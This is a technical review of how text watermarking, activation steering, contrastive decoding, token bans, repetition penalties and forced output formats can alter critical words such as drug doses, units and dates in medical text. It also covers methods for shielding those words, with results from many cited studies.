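Text is also harder to watermark when the model is more certain. With two candidates per match, SynthID-Text detected 86% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 38% of those from the 70B model. To detect 99% of single answers, a company would have to strengthen the watermark, and could lose some of the protection from the model's certainty. The results at standard settings suggest that average accuracy would hardly change if the company accepted lower detection on short texts.

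Rieff and colleagues sampled without a top-k limit, so the watermark could promote very unlikely tokens. Many of the misspellings and invented names probably came from these tokens, and a service that truncates the distribution to remove them before applying its watermark would avoid those errors. Truncation would do less to prevent an error such as "duration" for "frequency", because a plausible wrong word can be likely enough to remain after truncation.

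## Experiments on steering, contrastive decoding and forced formats

Developers also alter word choice on purpose, to give replies a warmer tone, block a forbidden term or fill in a database. In experiments, strong steering lowered accuracy on factual questions, and a repetition penalty made a small model miss more drug names. Forced formats had mixed effects on accuracy and can turn an obvious error into an entry that looks valid. Few of these studies examined drug names or clinical numbers, and none measured how often steering or contrastive decoding changes a dose, a unit or the word "not".

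### How steering moves a near-certain word

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, write steering as a change to the model's hidden state:

h̃ₜ = hₜ + mₜαv

Here hₜ is the hidden state at step t, v is the unit-length steering direction, and α is the steering strength. The gate mₜ is 1 where steering is on and 0 where it is off. Most methods steer at every token.

The final layer gives each token i its own list of weights, wᵢ, and computes the token's logit by multiplying these weights with the hidden state and adding up the results. If steering acted on the last hidden state, it would change the lead of token i over token j by

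α(wᵢ − wⱼ) · v

This amount doesn't depend on how certain the model is. Developers usually steer a middle layer instead, and the later layers then transform the change differently depending on the text. But the logits can still change at every step, including those where the model writes a dose.

The table shows how the same shift affects two positions, each with only two options. Without steering, the odds are 99 to one for "mg" over "mcg" and four to three for "Take" over "Start".

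| Shift towards the second option | Chance of "mcg" | Chance of "Start" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 43% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 67% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 85% |
| 5 | 60% | 99% |

A shift of 1 reverses the ranking of the opening verbs, which is harmless, and leaves "mg" much more likely than the wrong unit. As with a logit bias, greedy decoding would still choose "mg" until the shift passed 4.6. With sampling, a shift of 1 makes the wrong unit nearly three times as likely as before.

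A steering vector for a friendlier tone might favour either unit, since nobody chose it with units in mind. The vector stays the same at every step, whereas a watermark uses a key to pick a new green list each time. If the vector happens to favour "mcg", it may do so for every dose in a letter.

### Accuracy as steering gets stronger

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that converts a request such as "be funny" into changes to a model's internal features. Two Llama models answered 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, in each of 14 styles. The researchers compared steering with asking for the style in the prompt.

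| Model | Accuracy with no style | Style requested in the prompt | Auto Steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% |
| Llama 70B | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% |

The loss in accuracy varied by style. The smaller model scored 60.8% when steered to be concise, 32.2% when humorous and 24.7% when educational. Guessing among four options would give 25%. Replies without a readable answer counted as wrong, so broken text explains part of the loss. The smaller model's average coherence score fell from 4.57 to 2.24 out of 5, which most readers would notice. The larger model's accuracy dropped by 12 points, but its coherence still averaged 3.89, so its errors may be harder to spot.

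Weaker steering does less damage. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which strengths of +1 and −1 lowered MMLU scores by only a couple of points. In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025), MMLU scores fell sharply between strengths of 50 and 150 and approached zero above that.

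Steering strengths aren't on a common scale. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used a maximum strength of 50 for a Gemma model when steering only the output tokens, but 3 when steering the prompt as well. A developer therefore can't assume that a strength found safe in one study will be safe in another system.

Arithmetic breaks down in a similar way. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) steered a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on school maths problems. At a constant strength of 600, the model wrote "Since Since Since", while at 200 it kept some of its accuracy. Results were best when the strength decreased during the answer, perhaps because this kept the later calculations closer to the unsteered model's.

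*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) tested steering in Llama 3.1 8B on 1,273 medical exam questions. The hidden states contained weak but reliable signs of failure, but adding fixed vectors based on those signs did not correct the failures either. The added vector was not trivially small: at a strength of 1.5, it was about 17% as large as the hidden state.

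In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), steering one behaviour changed roughly 22 to 33 others, depending on the model. Steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007, while the effects counted as significant were at least 0.10. The side effects therefore came from the particular directions used, rather than from disturbing the model in general. However, the behaviours were traits such as initiative, and a model could get a dose wrong without any of them changing.

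### Steering only some tokens

If steering every token damages the text, a system could steer fewer. Eshraghi and colleagues compared ways of choosing which tokens to steer, while holding the direction, strength and number of steered tokens roughly constant. One method picks the tokens whose hidden states are least aligned with the target behaviour. Another, CLABS, also takes account of recent tokens, so it steers more when a whole passage has moved away from that behaviour. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B with a vector meant to reduce toxicity. A preference above 50% means the judge, GPT-5 mini, preferred the steered replies more often than the unsteered ones.

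| Tokens steered | Perplexity | Preference for steered reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | – |
| All | 41.2 | 43.2% |
| Random half | 30.2 | 50.1% |
| Half with the highest entropy | 28.1 | 54.0% |
| Half least aligned with the target | 24.5 | 57.1% |
| Half chosen by CLABS | 23.9 | 56.2% |

The alignment gates also changed behaviour more than the entropy and random gates did, with two to three times the effect at the smallest budgets.

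A gate that selects tokens unlike the target could still be a poor choice for medical text. A dosing instruction has little to do with an emotion such as sadness, so the gate might select exactly the drug name and the dose. The entropy gate would leave "mg" alone, but it would steer many dates and disease terms, which often have high entropy. Eshraghi and colleagues measured toxicity, emotion and general quality, so we can't tell from their results which gate does less harm to facts.

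Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, compared ways of choosing which tokens to steer. Entropy beat random choice, position in the text and attention patterns on tests of safety and helpfulness, and steering 20% to 80% of tokens gave the best trade-offs. Their method changes token probabilities directly rather than adding a vector. A second model scores each likely next token, and the software multiplies the token's probability by e^(βV), where V is the score and β sets the strength.

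The difference in method may explain the disagreement. Hu and colleagues' scorer chooses among tokens the model already considers likely, so it has the most options where several are likely. Eshraghi and colleagues used the entropy rule without the scorer, to decide when to apply a fixed vector.

*GAPS* (2026) uses a finer gate that steers each neuron only if its current activity looks more like the unwanted behaviour than the wanted one. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) argues that an instruction in the prompt works like steering with a different strength at each token. That could be why Sprejer and colleagues found no loss of accuracy when they asked their models for a style, though they didn't test this explanation.

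Some steering methods target the critical fact itself. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) derives its vectors from pairs of good and bad answers about a patient's record. In one pair, the record lists an allergy to Percocet, the question is about naproxen, and the good answer is "No". Such a set also needs enough pairs where the good answer is "Yes", or the vector might just favour "No" and the steered model could deny a real allergy.

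### Contrastive decoding and its cutoff

The original version of contrastive decoding subtracted a small model's predictions from a large one's. Context-aware decoding (CAD) compares the same model with and without a source document, and DoLa compares the model's last layer with an earlier one. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) gives a common form, in which the new logit of token i is

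(1 + β)sᵢ − βaᵢ

Here sᵢ is the logit from the stronger source, aᵢ is the logit from the weaker one, and β sets the strength of the contrast. The formula applies only to tokens that pass a cutoff:

pᵢ ≥ c × (probability of the top token)

The probabilities in the cutoff come from the stronger source, and the software discards every token that fails.

Unlike temperature and truncation, contrastive decoding can move the correct word ahead of a wrong word that the model ranked first. Suppose the correct word is "weekly". With the patient's record in its context, the model gives "daily" 60% and "weekly" 40%. Without the record, it gives "daily" 90% and "weekly" 10%. The record makes "weekly" more likely, but "daily" still ranks first. With β = 1, the odds for "weekly" become (0.4/0.6)² ÷ (0.1/0.9), or four to one, and its probability rises to 80%.

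The same subtraction can harm a near-certain word. An older version, described in *Speculative Contrastive Decoding* (2023), scores each word only by the difference between its two log-probabilities. If both sources give "mg" a probability of 99%, its score is zero. If the stronger source gives "mcg" 1% and the weaker one gives it 0.1%, "mcg" scores 2.3 and outranks "mg". *Watermarking for Factuality* (2025) warns that contrast can make a certain decision ambiguous when both sources are confident. *PromptCD* (2026) notes that it can inflate the scores of even nonsensical tokens if the weaker source gives them extremely low probabilities.

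The cutoff, which is the min-p rule applied before the contrast, prevents this. With c = 0.1, "mcg" would need a probability of at least 9.9% to remain a candidate. If any token has a probability above 91%, it is the only one left, and the contrast has no effect. This also happens when the likely token is wrong. If the model that has read the record wrongly gives "daily" 97%, the cutoff removes the correct word, "weekly", before the contrast can raise its probability.

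*APCD* (Zheng, Wu and Zhong, 2026) tested several of these methods on medical questions with an 8-billion-parameter medical model. The paper's own method, also called APCD, starts three continuations at an uncertain point, contrasts them with one another and returns the one with the lowest perplexity. The table gives percentage accuracy on four question sets. GPT-4o-mini extracted and checked the final answers.

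| Method | NEJM | MedMCQA | MedQA | MedB-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 71.5 | 71.0 | 82.8 | 75.6 |
| Top-k and top-p sampling | 73.6 | 74.0 | 85.2 | 77.6 |
| DoLa, lower layers | 73.1 | 72.9 | 84.5 | 74.0 |
| DoLa, upper layers | 11.5 | 17.5 | 12.7 | 8.1 |
| APCD without contrast | 77.8 | 75.1 | 86.3 | 77.9 |
| APCD | 78.0 | 76.9 | 86.7 | 78.3 |

Most of APCD's gain over greedy decoding came from trying three continuations, and the contrast added 0.2 to 1.8 points. DoLa with lower layers beat greedy decoding on three sets but did not beat ordinary sampling on any. With upper layers it did worse than random guessing, which means many replies must have lacked a usable answer. The upper layers may already agree so closely with the last layer that subtracting them removes most of the useful signal.

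CAD did worse than greedy decoding on general knowledge questions. On TriviaQA, for example, its accuracy was 1.9 to 4.2 points lower across three Llama models. But the published TriviaQA prompt contains only two worked examples and a question, with no source document, so CAD had little relevant context to contrast. The result is therefore weak evidence of how CAD would perform on a patient's record.

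Presacan and colleagues compared DoLa with greedy decoding on five medical text tasks. DoLa scored slightly lower on four and slightly higher on the fifth, summarization.

The cutoff may account for some of the improvements reported for contrastive decoding. According to *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025), which studied models that describe images, the cutoff removes so many options that sampling becomes almost greedy. Researchers who compare contrastive decoding only with plain sampling can therefore mistake the benefit of the cutoff for a benefit of the contrast. A fair test needs a third condition that uses the cutoff alone.

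### Banned and boosted words

A ban is a logit bias so negative that the token's probability becomes zero. It acts on tokens, but users usually want to ban words. Suppose a model has written "meth" and gives "ot" 97%, "adone" 2% and everything else 1%. If a user has banned "ot" because it is part of another unwanted word, the remaining probabilities scale up, "adone" rises to 67%, and the model writes methadone instead of methotrexate. Banning the whole sequence "meth, ot, rex, ate" avoids this error, but if the ban takes effect only at the last token, the model has already written "methotrex" and has to end the word some other way.

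This example is constructed, and the experiments on bans and biases didn't look for such substitutions. *Don't Say It!* (2026) has models play Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using certain related words. It compares forbidding these words in the prompt, blocking them during generation and suppressing the concepts in the model's internal representations. Taboo differs from writing a prescription, which has to name the drug, because a player can usually find a paraphrase.

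*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) trained a fixed bias to improve accuracy on maths problems. The bias lowered the logits of 5,602 tokens. Many belonged to long-winded explanations or leftover web code, but they also included "because", "II" and "III". The paper suggests that "II" and "III" are easy to hallucinate as labels in geometry problems, and stresses that the tokens aren't wrong in themselves. In a clinical note, they can give the stage of a tumour, so a bias that helps with geometry could make a model less likely to state the right stage.

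### Copying under a repetition penalty

*Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (Jayaraman, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a test of critical words. Jayaraman built a phone app that photographs a prescription, converts the image to text and has a 270-million-parameter Gemma model list the drugs, using a repetition penalty of 1.3. He ran the same 49 photographs of 15 invented prescriptions with and without the penalty.

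The system found 6 of 76 drug entries with the penalty and 13 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was 3 to 16 percentage points. On typed prescriptions alone, removing the penalty raised the share found from 19% to 39%. Almost none of the handwritten drug names reached the model in readable form, so no setting could have helped much with those.

Jayaraman suggests that the penalty counted the drug names in the prompt as already used and so discouraged the model from copying them. He didn't test this explanation, but the penalty does work this way in common software. It was meant to stop the model from copying text such as "ZolvaX", a made-up drug in the instructions. Without the penalty, that name appeared in seven raw outputs, and a simple filter removed every one.

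Correcting grammar also requires a model to copy most of its input. *Precision–Recall Trade-off on the Inference Level for LLMs in Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) varied the penalty for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. On one test, raising it from 1.0 (no penalty) to 1.1 lowered precision, the share of the model's corrections that were right, from 45.4% to 40.4%. Recall, the share of errors it fixed, fell only from 69.4% to 68.3%. On another test, precision fell while recall rose slightly. The penalty evidently made the model change words it should have left alone.

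Hollows notes that Ollama, a popular program for running models on personal computers, applies a penalty of 1.1 by default. In his tests, that setting lowered the share of valid JSON only from 97% to 95.5%, while a penalty of 1.3 lowered it to 23%. But validity depends on brackets and quotation marks, so a file with a wrong dose can still be valid. At 1.3, limiting the penalty to the last 64 tokens, as llama.cpp does by default, reduced validity further, to 12%, because it concentrated the penalty on the punctuation the format needed next.

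### How a forced format works

*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes how grammar-constrained decoding enforces a format. At each step, a checker tests which tokens could continue the text without breaking the rules and returns a mask with a 1 for each allowed token and a 0 for every other. The software sets the probabilities of the disallowed tokens to zero and scales up the rest:

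qᵢ = mᵢpᵢ / Σⱼ mⱼpⱼ

Here mᵢ is the mask value for token i, pᵢ is its original probability and qᵢ is the new one.

If a field called "dose" accepts only numbers, it will contain a number even if the source doesn't give one. Suppose a letter mentions methotrexate without a dose, and the model assigns a probability of 95% to "null" (no dose given), 3% to "7" and 2% to "10". If the format doesn't allow "null", the software chooses "7" 60% of the time and "10" 40% of the time, so the output always contains an invented dose.

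Rules can also exclude the right answer. If a dose field accepts only whole numbers and the model has begun to write 7.5, the mask removes the decimal point after the "7". The model then has to stop at 7 or add another digit, and it may add the 5 that would have followed the decimal point, giving 75. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) calls a method "minimally invasive" if it still permits every valid output the model could have produced. Decoding software can meet that standard and still produce this tenfold overdose, because rules that leave out decimals make 7.5 invalid.

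Low entropy is a poor sign of model confidence when output is constrained. *When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution* (2026) found that constraints consistently lowered entropy and could suppress tokens to which the model had given high probability. If a constraint allows only one token, the entropy is zero even if the model originally gave that token a probability of 0.001. Software that looks for uncertain words should therefore use the probabilities from before the constraint is applied.

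### Closed lists of names

A format can also limit a field to names on a list. The software stores the names in a prefix tree, which branches wherever two names first differ, and allows only tokens that continue a listed name. *GRAFT* (2026) uses such a tree to make a model produce identifiers of real scientific papers.

A model restricted to a list of drug names can't invent one, but it can still write the wrong one. The watermarked model that wrote "Pentaprazole" for pantoprazole would have had to continue from "Penta" to a listed name such as pentazocine, an opioid painkiller, or pentamidine, which treats a severe lung infection. Neither would look like a spelling mistake. Beam search, which GRAFT runs with 50 candidates, reduces this risk because another candidate may begin with "panto".

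Models often produce real but wrong entries even when their output isn't restricted to a list. *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* had GPT-5 assign procedure codes to reports of brain tumour operations. Nonexistent codes and real codes that didn't fit the operation occurred about equally often. Nonexistent codes are easy to detect because they match no entry. A closed list would eliminate them, but it wouldn't remove the real but wrong codes and might produce more of them.

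Jayaraman's results show that output in a valid format can still be mostly wrong. His model had to write its list in a fixed JSON structure, but without further filters it produced 45 entries that matched no drug on the prescription. Some were clinic names or advice in the field for a drug name. Only 11% of all its entries were correct.

### Whether format constraints reduce accuracy

Recent studies differ on how much enforcing a format lowers accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) separates the effect of asking for JSON from that of the token mask that enforces it. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by −3.4 to +5.7 percentage points. With the task and format unchanged, adding the mask lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B.

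*Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) reports an even larger drop. The 405-billion-parameter Hermes 4 produced correct output on the first attempt 92.5% of the time when it wrote JSON freely and 35.0% of the time under constraints, though it reached 100% after rounds of repair. A weaker model improved under constraints, from 0% to 75%.

*Constrained Decoding* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. When the prompt asked for the same format that the mask enforced, constrained output was consistently more accurate than unconstrained output. The paper argues that a mask that removes only invalid text shouldn't harm performance, and the formula for q supports this. The sum in the formula's denominator is at most 1, so the mask never lowers the probability of an allowed token, and every complete answer that fits the format is at least as likely as before. If the scorer counts badly formatted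 answers as wrong, the chance of a right answer therefore can't fall.

A mask can't lower the chance of a wrong answer in the right format either. Suppose a model gives a correct, valid dose 80% of the time, a wrong but valid dose 5% of the time and an unreadable reply the other 15%. With a mask, it might give the correct dose 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. Accuracy would rise by ten points, but twice as many wrong doses would reach the database.

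By the same argument, a loss of 25 points or more suggests that either the scorer accepted answers from the free run that the mask would have forbidden, or the mask blocked something it should have allowed. Reasoning is an obvious candidate for what was blocked. *Constrained Decoding* accepts that reasoning inside JSON can be worse than reasoning freely. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns of a "wrong answer, valid schema" result, and explains that a small model may need to write out intermediate steps, which a rigid format forces into fields designed for other software.

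Copying a number needs less reasoning than solving a problem, and current models do it well. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) had six models transfer results from the tables of ten scientific papers into JSON. The models sometimes included different rows, but all of them could copy the numbers correctly.

Clinical reports may be harder. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values* (2026), models extracted blood flow measurements from reports on coronary arteries. Constraints were crucial for getting values in the required form, but all the accuracy measures tended to fall with Guidance, a program that enforces formats. The share of measurements that the models found fell the most. Someone can at least notice a missing value. The authors considered the most critical type of error to be a false extraction, where the model reports a value that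 nobody measured.

Forced formats can also hide the damage from other settings. A repetition penalty of 1.3 breaks most JSON, which a developer would notice. If a grammar forces every bracket and comma into place, the files will be valid, but the penalty still applies to the numbers inside them.

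## Tests of methods that shield critical words

To shield critical words from a watermark, software can choose which tokens to exempt by their entropy, their grammatical class or the facts in a source document, or it can restrict the watermark to one part of the output. In tests on facts, matching tokens to the source prevented most of the errors, while an entropy threshold prevented none. Other systems copy critical text instead of generating it, or check the values afterwards.

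### Marking only uncertain tokens

In *Who Wrote this Code?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023) designed SWEET for computer code, where one wrong token can break the whole program. In one example, the correct word after "return" was "sum". The plain green-list method had put "sum" on the red list and "mean" on the green list, so the model wrote "mean" and the program failed.

SWEET applies the green-list bias only where the entropy of the next-token distribution is above a threshold. The detector recalculates the entropies, discards the tokens below the threshold and computes the usual z-score from the rest.

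Lee and colleagues prove that discarding predictable tokens raises the guaranteed minimum for the expected z-score, as long as the threshold doesn't discard too many. For the discharge letter with 40 open positions and 160 near-certain ones, the guaranteed minimum rises from 1.5 to 3.0 at δ = 2. The theorem requires at least about 5% of the letter's tokens to remain, and 20% do.

The method worked well on HumanEval, a set of Python problems. Without a watermark, 33.4% of the programs written by StarCoder, an open code model, passed their tests. With SWEET, 32.6% passed, and the detector identified 83.5% of the programs as watermarked, with a false alarm rate below 5%. With a plain green list, only 25.3% passed, and the detector identified 65.2%.

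On two other problem sets, SWEET had a higher detection rate than the green list at nearly equal code quality. On MBPP, 33.8% of programs worked with SWEET and 34.5% with the green list, but the detection rate was 59.0% for SWEET and 17.8% for the green list. On DS-1000, which covers data science, about 24% of programs worked with either watermark, and the detection rate was 38.4% for SWEET and 15.2% for the green list. But raising SWEET's detection rate on DS-1000 to 64.9% lowered the share of working programs to 18.8%, compared with 26.3% without a watermark.

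An entropy threshold suits code better than medical facts partly because of variable names. Lee and colleagues found that these names make up a large proportion of a program's high-entropy tokens. A programmer can call a variable "total" or "result" without changing what the program does, so a watermark can safely influence the choice. In clinical text, the uncertain tokens often include disease names, dates and numbers, which helps to explain SWEET's poor results in Ye and colleagues' tests on facts.

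### Using entropy in the detector

A detector can also take entropy into account without any change to how the model writes. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method*, give each token a weight that grows with its spike entropy. Their method, EWD, computes

z = (sum of green tokens' weights − γΣW) / √(γ(1 − γ)ΣW²)

where W is a token's weight and the sums run over the whole text. In the simplest version, W is the token's spike entropy minus the lowest possible value. At δ = 2, a position with four equally likely options then counts about 41 times as much as the "mg" after "7.5".

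Lu and colleagues applied three detectors to the same programs, all watermarked with a plain green list. At a 1% false alarm rate, the ordinary detector recognised 33.1% of the HumanEval programs, SWEET's detector 45.5% and EWD 46.6%. On MBPP, the rates were 11.5%, 40.9% and 56.7%. On news text, which has more positions where several words would fit, all three recognised nearly all the watermarked texts.

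EWD doesn't shield any word, but it could let a provider use a weaker watermark. In the discharge letter, a δ of 1 with EWD gives an average z-score of 2.3, slightly more than a δ of 2 gives with the ordinary detector. Lowering δ from 2 to 1 would reduce the average chance that "mcg" replaces "mg" from 2.3% to 1.3%.

The two papers on facts and detection use the same SWEET threshold, 0.695, but Lu and colleagues apply it to spike entropy. An even choice between "left" and "right" has a spike entropy of 0.72, compared with a Shannon entropy of 0.693, so SWEET would watermark it. A developer who copies the threshold without checking which entropy measure it applies to may therefore watermark a word that the original setting protected.

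SWEET and EWD both need the original model, and ideally the original prompt, to recalculate entropy. A hospital checking a letter may have neither. *Invisible Entropy* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the model with a 130-million-parameter system that reads the preceding text and predicts only whether the next token's entropy is high or low, because predicting the exact entropy proved too difficult. A second component adjusts the threshold for each text, looking for a setting that marks fewer tokens but leaves more green ones.

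On HumanEval, Invisible Entropy detected the watermark in 78.7% of programs with a false-alarm rate below 5%, and 29.4% of the programs worked. SWEET, using the original 15.5-billion-parameter model, reached 78.9% and 30.1%. Invisible Entropy's small system worked best when it was also used during generation to select where to place the watermark. Its mistakes could then harm the text, for example if it classed a near-certain "mg" as uncertain and exposed it to the watermark's bias. Gu and colleagues trained it on programming problems, so a medical version would need new training and tests.

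*Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) objects that SWEET and EWD consider only one token at a time. A text as a whole can allow more variation than its individual tokens suggest. "Take 7.5 mg once weekly" and "Once a week, take 7.5 mg" give the same instruction, although most tokens within each version are predictable. A watermark could choose between such complete wordings without changing the dose, if the software verified that both meant the same thing.

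### Protecting whole classes of words

A method can use parts of speech to choose protected words without running the model. *Watermarking with Low-Entropy POS-Guided Token Partitioning and Z-Score-Driven Dynamic Bias* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts nouns and adjectives on a fixed "blue list" that never receives a bias. The list covers 36% of a Llama model's tokens. The usual red and green lists still apply to verbs, adverbs and other words.

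This rule would protect the choice between "mg" and "mcg", because both are nouns and neither receives a bias, so their relative odds stay the same. But "not" normally counts as an adverb, and numbers are neither nouns nor adjectives, so the watermark could still change a dose or remove a negation. "Daily" can be an adjective or an adverb, and a fixed list has to put it in one class. Fragments such as the "ot" in methotrexate have no grammatical class.

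Li and colleagues chose nouns and adjectives because these had the lowest average entropy in their measurements (0.28 for nouns and 0.30 for adjectives, compared with 0.37 for verbs). They also cite *Less is More* (2024) in support, but that paper measured the entropy of the token after a noun, verb or determiner, not of the word itself. It found high entropy after determiners such as "the" and recommends watermarking there. In a clinical note, however, the word after "the" may be critical, such as "left" or the name of a disease.

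The blue list made text more natural. In one test, the full method raised perplexity by 11.6%, compared with 21.3% without the list. Part of the method's remaining advantage over a plain green list comes from reducing the bias once the text has a strong enough signal. The new bias is δ divided by the logarithm of the current z-score, so with natural logarithms a z-score of 8 cuts a δ of 2 to about 1. Li and colleagues tested perplexity, variety and resistance to editing, but not factual accuracy. Since wrong numbers can have low perplexity, these results don't show that the method prevents dosing errors.

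A system can also favour important words instead of exempting them. *AGMark* (2026), designed for models that describe images, scores candidate tokens by relevance and moves some of the most relevant from the red list to the green list. It moves the least relevant green tokens to the red list to keep the green list the same size. When the model is nearly certain, it protects a larger share of the candidates. These swaps prevent the watermark from favouring an irrelevant word over a relevant one. But if "left" and "right" both score as relevant, both get the same boost, and the choice between them stays as uncertain as before.

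### Exempting facts found in the source

When the source document is available, software can find the words to protect in it. Ye and colleagues used entity recognition and pattern matching to extract names, dates, numbers and identifiers from each source paragraph, and exempted their tokens from the watermark's bias. They call this the token intervention. Their attention intervention raises the model's attention to the source tokens that state the facts. Its strength depends on the watermark's signal so far and the position in the answer, a relationship the researchers fitted on separate data.

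The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's net loss of factual accuracy, in percentage points, after the researchers readjusted each watermark to reach the stated detection rate.

| Watermark | No protection, 90% detection | Token intervention, 90% | Both interventions, 90% | Both interventions, 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 12.9 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 6.3 |
| SWEET | 15.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| GumbelSoft | 8.3 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
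| DiPmark | 6.8 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Gumbel-max | 3.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| SynthID-style | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.1 |

The token intervention removed most of SWEET's loss, which supports the view that many facts had been above its entropy threshold. The choice of watermark also matters. At 98% detection and without any protection, the SynthID-style watermark lost 4.8 points and Gumbel-max lost 5.5. The green list lost more than either, even with two interventions.

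Ye and colleagues tried two contrastive methods for reducing hallucinations in general, DoLa and DeCoRe, but these helped less. DeCoRe contrasts the model with a version that is worse at retrieving facts from the context. The next table compares them under the green list at 90% detection.

| Protection | Accuracy lost (points) | Perplexity | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9 | 12.98 | 1.48 |
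| DoLa | 9.6 | 2.84 | 1.40 |
| DeCoRe | 3.2 | 6.74 | 1.10 |
| Token intervention | 2.4 | 6.20 | 1.47 |
| Both interventions | 0.9 | 5.35 | 1.46 |

Of all these protections, DoLa produced the most fluent text but preserved the fewest facts, leaving three-quarters of the factual loss uncorrected. A developer who judged the protections by perplexity would therefore choose DoLa. DeCoRe preserved nearly as many facts as the token intervention but slowed generation by about a quarter.

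### A flaw in the published token rule

The token intervention exempts only tokens that appear in the source's facts, so a wrong token that doesn't appear there can still receive a boost. Suppose the source gives a meeting date of May 12, and the logit for "12" is 3 higher than the logit for "21". Because "12" is exempt and "21" is not, the gap shrinks to 1 whenever "21" is green and receives its boost of 2.

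The table gives the average chance of an error for this date and for the unit after "7.5", assuming only the correct token appears in the source. Each case has two candidates, half the vocabulary is green, and δ is 2.

| Rule | "21" instead of "12" | "mcg" instead of "mg" |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| Ordinary green list | 9.3% | 2.3% |
| Correct token exempt | 15.8% | 4.0% |
| Whole position exempt | 4.7% | 1.0% |

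Exempting only the correct token is worse than no protection. Under an ordinary green list, the correct token is green half the time, and its boost then offsets or outweighs any boost to the wrong token. The exemption removes the correct token's boost but leaves the wrong token's in place.

The measured losses nevertheless fell sharply, so this situation can't have been typical. Each paragraph contained at least three facts of the same type, and the most likely wrong answer may often have been another of these facts. The correct and wrong tokens would then both be exempt, and the watermark wouldn't change their relative odds. The software may also have exempted whole positions, as Ye and colleagues did when they measured attention.

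How a model splits numbers into tokens also affects the result. In the glucose example, the correct values were 145–162, 210 and 78, and the watermarked answer changed 162 to 160 and 78 to about 73. A Llama model has a single token for 162, so the rule would exempt "162" but not "160". A Qwen model writes one digit at a time, and the source values contain both 2 and 0, so the watermark would not bias the choice between 162 and 160. But the source values don't contain a 3, so the watermark could still favour 73 over 78.

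Switching off the watermark for the whole position avoids these problems, but the software has to recognise that the position is critical before the model chooses a token. It could check whether the model's top candidate is a fact from the source, but this would miss cases where a wrong number already ranks first. A broader rule could exempt all digits, units and drug names, whether or not they appear in the source, so that right and wrong candidates would be treated equally.

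### How a detector finds the exempt tokens

Ye and colleagues don't explain how their detector treats exempt tokens. The simplest detector would count every token, including the exempt ones, which carry no signal. Suppose a fully watermarked text would have a z-score of 4, with the signal spread evenly. If a fifth of the tokens are exempt and the detector counts them anyway, the score falls to 3.2. If the detector can skip them, the score falls only to 3.6.

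The detector would need the same source document to skip exactly the right tokens. For a discharge letter, that could mean giving a patient's medical record to whoever wants to check the letter. Exempting a fixed list of digits, units and drug names avoids this, because the detector can find them in the letter itself. But this would exempt more tokens than necessary, and a medication list might contain few tokens that aren't exempt.

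A provider could make up for the lost signal by biasing the other words more strongly. The readjustment in the experiment did something similar, and it may have caused some of the remaining errors by changing more of the text before each fact.

### Why local protection weakens as the text gets longer

The token intervention does not remove prefix drift. In Ye and colleagues' tests, the loss the intervention removed stayed about the same throughout an answer, while the remaining loss grew and exceeded the removed loss after about 70 tokens.

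A small change per word can produce this pattern. In an invented example, the logit for "12" is 3 higher than the logit for "21" at the start of an answer, and each watermarked word reduces that lead by an average of 0.02. After 70 words the lead is 1.6, and the chance of writing "21" has risen from 4.7% to 16.8%, even if the watermark is off at that position. Real drift may be less regular.

The attention intervention is meant to restore the lead, but it can't repair every answer. In one glucose example, the watermarked text was garbled and contained wrong numbers. With both interventions, the model gave the correct range of 145–162 mg/dL but omitted the specific value, falsely stating that it "was not listed". The source gave both the peak and the night-time low.

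Many such failures remain with strong watermarks. With both interventions and 98% detection, the green list still lowered accuracy by 6.3 points, or a net 63 more wrong answers per 1,000. Ye and colleagues recommend keeping the watermark away from numbers, dates, identifiers and citations, and from earlier positions that influence them. The second part is hard to do because any earlier word might influence them.

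### Marking only the final answer

Reasoning models write a long, usually hidden, chain of reasoning before the answer, so a watermark can be applied to the answer alone. Rieff and colleagues compared this with watermarking both parts. They tested a green-list watermark with δ at 1, 3 and 5 on four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and had another model rate the reasoning on six measures.

With the full watermark, the reasoning was less efficient, used less precise medical terms, and focused more on wrong options. Its agreement with the final answer and its diagnostic accuracy hardly changed. With only the answer watermarked, the ratings on all six measures and the share of responses that the judge considered potentially harmful matched the results without a watermark. Rieff and colleagues call this approach "essentially free".

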